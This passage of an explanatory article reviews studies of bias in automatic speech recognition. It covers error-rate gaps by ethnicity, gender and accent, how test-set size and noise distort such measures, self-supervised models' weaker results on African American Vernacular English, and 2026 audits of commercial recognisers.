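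For the newer models, ethnicity may not fully explain the gap in error rates between men and women. If every Black speaker in Fair-Speech were a man, and gender itself made no difference, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B would have a WER of about 6.6% for men and 3.1% for women. The reported gap is at least that large, even though some of the Black speakers are women. Black men may have higher error rates than Black women, as in Koenecke and colleagues' audit, where Black men also used more features of African American Vernacular English.

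### How a test set can create or hide a gap

Fair-Speech has about 45 recordings per speaker, so a group can reach Ginjala and colleagues' minimum of 50 recordings with only two people. Their most extreme result is hard to interpret for this reason. For Whisper small, the ratio of the highest to the lowest WER across first languages is 15, with 14.3% for French speakers and 1.0% for Filipino speakers, but each figure may come from only a few people. Even among the ethnic groups, one has 17 speakers and another has 22, fewer than the 35 or so that Herron and colleagues recommend for detecting a 10-point difference.

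A ratio of worst to best also exaggerates differences when there are many groups. Suppose seven groups of 35 speakers each all have a true WER of 5%, and individual speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 5 points. By chance alone, the highest and lowest group averages would typically differ by about 2.3 points, which gives a ratio of about 1.6.

Herron and colleagues advise averaging each person's recordings before averaging over the group, so that people with more recordings don't count for more. They also remove extreme cases, since some Fair-Speech speakers have word error rates above 100%. Comparing age groups within middle age is a useful check, because voices change little in those years. A large gap between them, as in the raw Fair-Speech results, suggests that the groups differ in something other than age.

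Background noise can change both the size of the gap between groups and which group has the highest error rate. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash with three accents. In quiet recordings, the word error rate was 6.7% for American, 7.2% for Indian and 8.8% for British accents. With other voices in the background, it was 27% for American, 43% for Indian and 34% for British accents, though these figures have margins of error of 8 to 12 percentage points.

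Ginjala and colleagues found that moderate noise raised the accent ratio of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B from 1.82 to 2.96. Erasing 30% of each recording lowered the ethnicity ratios of all nine models because the transcripts became bad for every group. Inserting silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length raised Whisper small's accent ratio from 3.23 to 15.0, mainly because its WER for African accents quadrupled.

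Errors in the human reference transcripts, which may be more common for some groups, affect measured WER more as recognisers improve. A linguist at Meta checked 200 Fair-Speech transcripts and found an error rate of 1.47%, about half Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER for white speakers. If such errors added 1.47 points to every group's WER, the model's true ethnicity ratio would be about 5.3 instead of the measured 3.0.

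### African American Vernacular English and self-supervised models

Models that learn from untranscribed speech can use much larger pools of data, but these don't necessarily contain the varieties that recognisers handle badly. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) froze four such models and trained a recogniser on the output of each, using 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They tested the recognisers on interviews from the corpus of Black speakers that Koenecke and colleagues used, and on speech from young white speakers of mainstream American English.

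| Network | Pre-training speech | WER, African American | WER, mainstream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.8% | 65.3% | 1.15 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | About 1,000 hours of audiobooks | 52.8% | 37.2% | 1.42 |
| HuBERT | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 43.7% | 29.8% | 1.47 |
| WavLM | Varied, including podcasts and YouTube | 28.1% | 21.3% | 1.32 |
| XLS-R | About 437,000 hours in many languages | 52.7% | 39.0% | 1.35 |

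On average, pre-training removed 41% of the errors for African American Vernacular English and 51% for mainstream English, and the gap between the two widened in both absolute and relative terms. XLS-R was pre-trained on over 400 times as much speech as wav2vec 2.0 but did no better on African American speech, probably because most of its data was European Parliament recordings in 23 languages. WavLM, which was pre-trained on more varied English, did much better for both groups.

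Recording conditions may account for some of the difference between white and Black speakers, because only the white speakers sat in a soundproofed booth. Within the African American recordings, however, WER was higher when people used more features of the dialect, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61. The booth can't explain that pattern, since none of these speakers sat in it, although the use of cassettes in Princeville might explain some of it.

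Chang and colleagues also cite a WER of 11.2% on the same corpus for Google's Universal Speech Model, which was trained on 12 million hours of untranscribed speech. That is about a third of the average error rate in 2020, but it doesn't show whether the gap closed without a matching figure for white speakers.

### Commercial systems in the second half of 2026

The broadest recent audit comes from Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, published in July, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 40 recognisers, including products from Google, Microsoft and several specialist companies. All the systems for which they report a gap had higher error rates for non-native speakers of English than for native speakers, with differences ranging from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.04 points for AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro.

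Many systems did worst on accents from places where English is a common second language, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. The ten leading systems had WERs between 6.6% and 13.0% for these speakers and between 4.4% and 7.0% for native speakers. The accent test has only about an hour of speech, with ten clips for each of 23 accents, which is too little to rank systems reliably on any one accent. Gemini labelled the accents, and human reviewers checked the labels.

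Ayllon and colleagues also found that some recognisers had probably memorised public test sets. They silenced names and numbers in recordings from VoxPopuli, a popular benchmark, and some models still output the missing words. Most of the 11 models they examined failed at least one such check. Audits that use public recordings may therefore underestimate errors. *GigaSpeechBench* (June 2026) partly avoids this problem by using 10 hours of newly collected speech in each of six English accents, and its developers still found substantial gaps.

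Some commercial assistants now answer speech directly, so WER doesn't capture how well they understand it. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (September 2026) describes a test using comprehension questions in different voices, most likely synthetic. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly for general American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. A second closed system scored 94.6% and 89.8%.

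### What outsiders can't separate

None of these audits can show how much of a gap comes from scarce data, because developers rarely publish whose speech is in their training sets and often don't know themselves. Chang and colleagues note that the audiobooks used to train HuBERT come without demographic information, and the parliamentary recordings used to train WavLM come without explicit information about speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, reports that the five companies did not disclose the racial gap found in the 2020 audit as a risk, either before or after the audit was published.

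Even models in the same family seldom differ only in size. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on about five million hours of audio, mostly with machine-made transcripts, and the small and medium versions on 680,000 hours. The words that large-v3 invents could come from the extra parameters, the transcripts or something else. Ginjala and colleagues think that compressing the audio heavily before it reaches the decoder harms accent fairness, because Qwen3-ASR compresses it little and Granite compresses it a lot. But they acknowledge that these models also come from different companies and were trained on different data.

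*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question whether more data and larger models will shrink the remaining gap. It instead tests how two features of the dialect, separately and together, affect recognisers of different designs and sizes. Outsiders can run such tests without the training data, but only a developer can retrain the same model with more speech from one group and measure what changes.
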